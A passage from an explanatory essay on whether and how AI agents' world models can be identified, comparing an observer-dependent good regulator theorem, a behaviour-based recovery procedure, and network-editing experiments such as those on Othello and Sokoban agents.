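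Some definitions make the model depend even more on the observer. Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, prove that whenever an agent keeps itself or its surroundings within acceptable limits, an observer can interpret its internal states as beliefs about the environment that change consistently with what it senses. The observer decides what counts as acceptable, and a different observer might attribute different beliefs to the same agent. The beliefs can be trivial, which is how Virgo and colleagues explain simple robots that do their tasks with no apparent model. The theorem is so general that it can't distinguish an agent that predicts an enemy's path from one that only reacts to the enemy's current position.

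Richens and colleagues avoid this problem by recovering the environment's true probabilities rather than beliefs that would make the agent's behavior look rational. They note that an observer may be able to assign beliefs and preferences even to an agent that acts purely at random. Their procedure also works without access to the network and, unlike most probes, recovers how the game changes.

They are more critical of experiments that edit a network's activity. They argue that such experiments risk circular reasoning, because expecting an agent to adapt sensibly to the edit assumes that it already has a causal model. This objection does not apply to the Othello and Sokoban experiments, in which researchers tested whether the output changed to fit the edit instead of assuming that it would.

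Testing behavior alone can also miss an existing world model. An agent that predicts its game accurately but plans badly would fail too many goals for the theorem to apply. Richens and colleagues acknowledge that a probe might still find the model in such a case. Their procedure would be most informative for a game agent that accepts many goals. Today's standard Atari agents would need different training before anyone could try it on them.
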